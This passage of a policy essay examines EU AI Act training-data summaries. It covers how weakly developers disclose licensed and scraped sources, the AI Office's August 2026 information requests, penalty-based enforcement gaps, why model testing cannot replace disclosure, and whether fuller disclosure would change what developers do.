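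Larger developers received low grades for many reasons besides licensing. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so readers could not tell which web pages it contained. Some wrote that they "may use" a particular filter, which leaves open whether they did. Even the Swiss institute ticked "Yes" for crawlers in its July summary without naming a crawler or a website.

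Overseers have so far lost less from the licensing exemption than one would expect from the form, because they could not see the scraped sources either. The exemption will matter more if the AI Office forces developers to publish their lists of websites.

### The AI Office's first inquiries

Developers said little while the EU could not yet fine them. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January 2026 news report in which Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that developers were stalling and waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary.

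*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its August 2026 requests to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions. She did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

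A company that ignores one of these requests can receive a second, and then a fine if it still does not answer. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The inquiries could lead to more complete summaries, but a developer that gives the office a list of its licensors does not have to publish that list.

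The size of the penalty matters because disclosure can be expensive. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may prefer to break a disclosure law if full compliance would help people sue it for copyright or privacy violations. They call the weakness of enforcement mechanisms an "enforcement gap". Suppose full disclosure would add $5 million to a developer's expected legal costs. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove about 2,000 violations to change the developer's decision. The EU's maximum penalty of at least 15 million euros might be enough to change it.

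Private lawsuits do not fill this gap in California. People can sue under that law only if the developer's failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the civil penalty. A photographer, for example, would struggle to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure rather than the use of her pictures.

Developers have less reason to hide the source of licensed data than of scraped data, because the licensor has agreed to the use. This supports requiring more detail about licensed data, but the EU form requires less. This reasoning does not hold for a developer that suspects its licensor did not own everything it sold.

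### Testing the model instead

A defender of secrecy might reply that overseers should test models rather than examine their training data. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office can already run its own evaluations.

Testing is often the better method when the concern is what a model does. A researcher can check whether a recruitment tool treats women's applications differently by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous virus by asking it. The list of licensed journals would not answer either question.

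Tests are much weaker evidence of what a model was trained on than disclosure. According to Shen and colleagues, a model can memorise a passage without ever repeating it, so an overseer who fails to extract a newspaper article has not shown that the article was absent from the training data. A model can also reproduce a passage it was never trained on word for word by combining fragments from other texts. Questioning a model also cannot show whether a platform's users consented or whether a newspaper owned its photographs.

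Researchers can use statistical tests to estimate whether a model was trained on a given text, but these tests produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a test detects half the books a developer used and wrongly flags 5 percent of those the developer did not use. If an authors' group runs it on 1,000 books, of which the developer used 20, the test correctly flags 10 and wrongly flags 49. Only about one in six of the flagged books was in the training data.

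Now suppose the developer has named its licensors, and all 20 books come from a publisher with 100 titles. The group tests only those 100. It still finds 10 of the 20 books but wrongly flags only 4, so about 7 in 10 of the flagged books were in the data. The test is far more useful when the group knows whose books to check. Testing therefore works better alongside disclosure and can't fully replace it.

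Even when outside overseers have access to the model, the developer still controls much of the evidence. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive safety test and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose that they made these choices. An outside researcher who relies on a developer's published results has to accept those choices without seeing them.

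### Would fuller disclosure change anything?

Secrecy would be easier to accept if disclosure achieved little, a possibility Shen and colleagues take seriously. They describe an "impact gap" between publishing information and changing what companies do, and draw on experience with other kinds of disclosure.

Readers may not understand the disclosures they receive. Home buyers in the US can face 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan, and the forms have not stopped predatory lending. An ordinary chatbot user would find a list of several hundred licensors no easier to interpret.

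Customers who object to a model's training data may also have no alternative. If every model that writes good news summaries learned from copyrighted articles, a customer who objects to that can only do without. Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After US food companies had to disclose sesame, reports of it as an ingredient increased, because a company was less likely to face a penalty for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. A developer could similarly publish thousands of sources without indicating which mattered.

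Food labels have also been unreliable. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, which a regulator can measure by buying the food and testing it.

Supporters of waiver can fairly argue from these examples that a contract hiding a list of licensors does little harm if publishing the list would change nothing. But most of the failures concern ordinary consumers, who are not the most likely users of such a list. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to others. The AI Accountability Lab already does this with the EU summaries. Even if no chatbot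 user read a list of licensors, it could help a picture agency find its photographs or a researcher find a leaked exam.

Shen and colleagues also advise legislators to choose a clear aim for each disclosure, and warn that disclosure is the wrong tool for some aims. For licences, this advice supports requiring the licensor's name where it would help someone start an inquiry, but not publishing the price for the sake of openness or expecting a name to show whether a dataset contains abuse images.

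### The licensed share of training data

Overseers lose more when developers obtain a larger share of their training data under licence. The number of known licensing deals has grown since 2023, but that share may not have grown, because developers may have increased their use of other data just as fast.

Undisclosed licensed data could be a tiny share of training data by volume. Apertus 1.5 was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, and the invented Irish archive, at about 2.4 billion tokens, would equal 0.014 percent of that. A developer would need about 700 such archives to reach 10 percent.

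Licensed data can matter more than its share of the training data suggests. A developer may train the model on a good textbook several times, or save licensed material for fine-tuning, where a small dataset can noticeably change how the model behaves. Some image generators, such as Bria 3.2, are trained entirely on licensed data.

Overseers cannot tell from the public summaries how much of a model's training data falls under the lighter disclosure duty, because the EU form does not require developers to state how much they licensed. The AI Office could add one field for the percentage of text, images, audio and video that a developer licensed. Developers would not have to name licensors or reveal prices.
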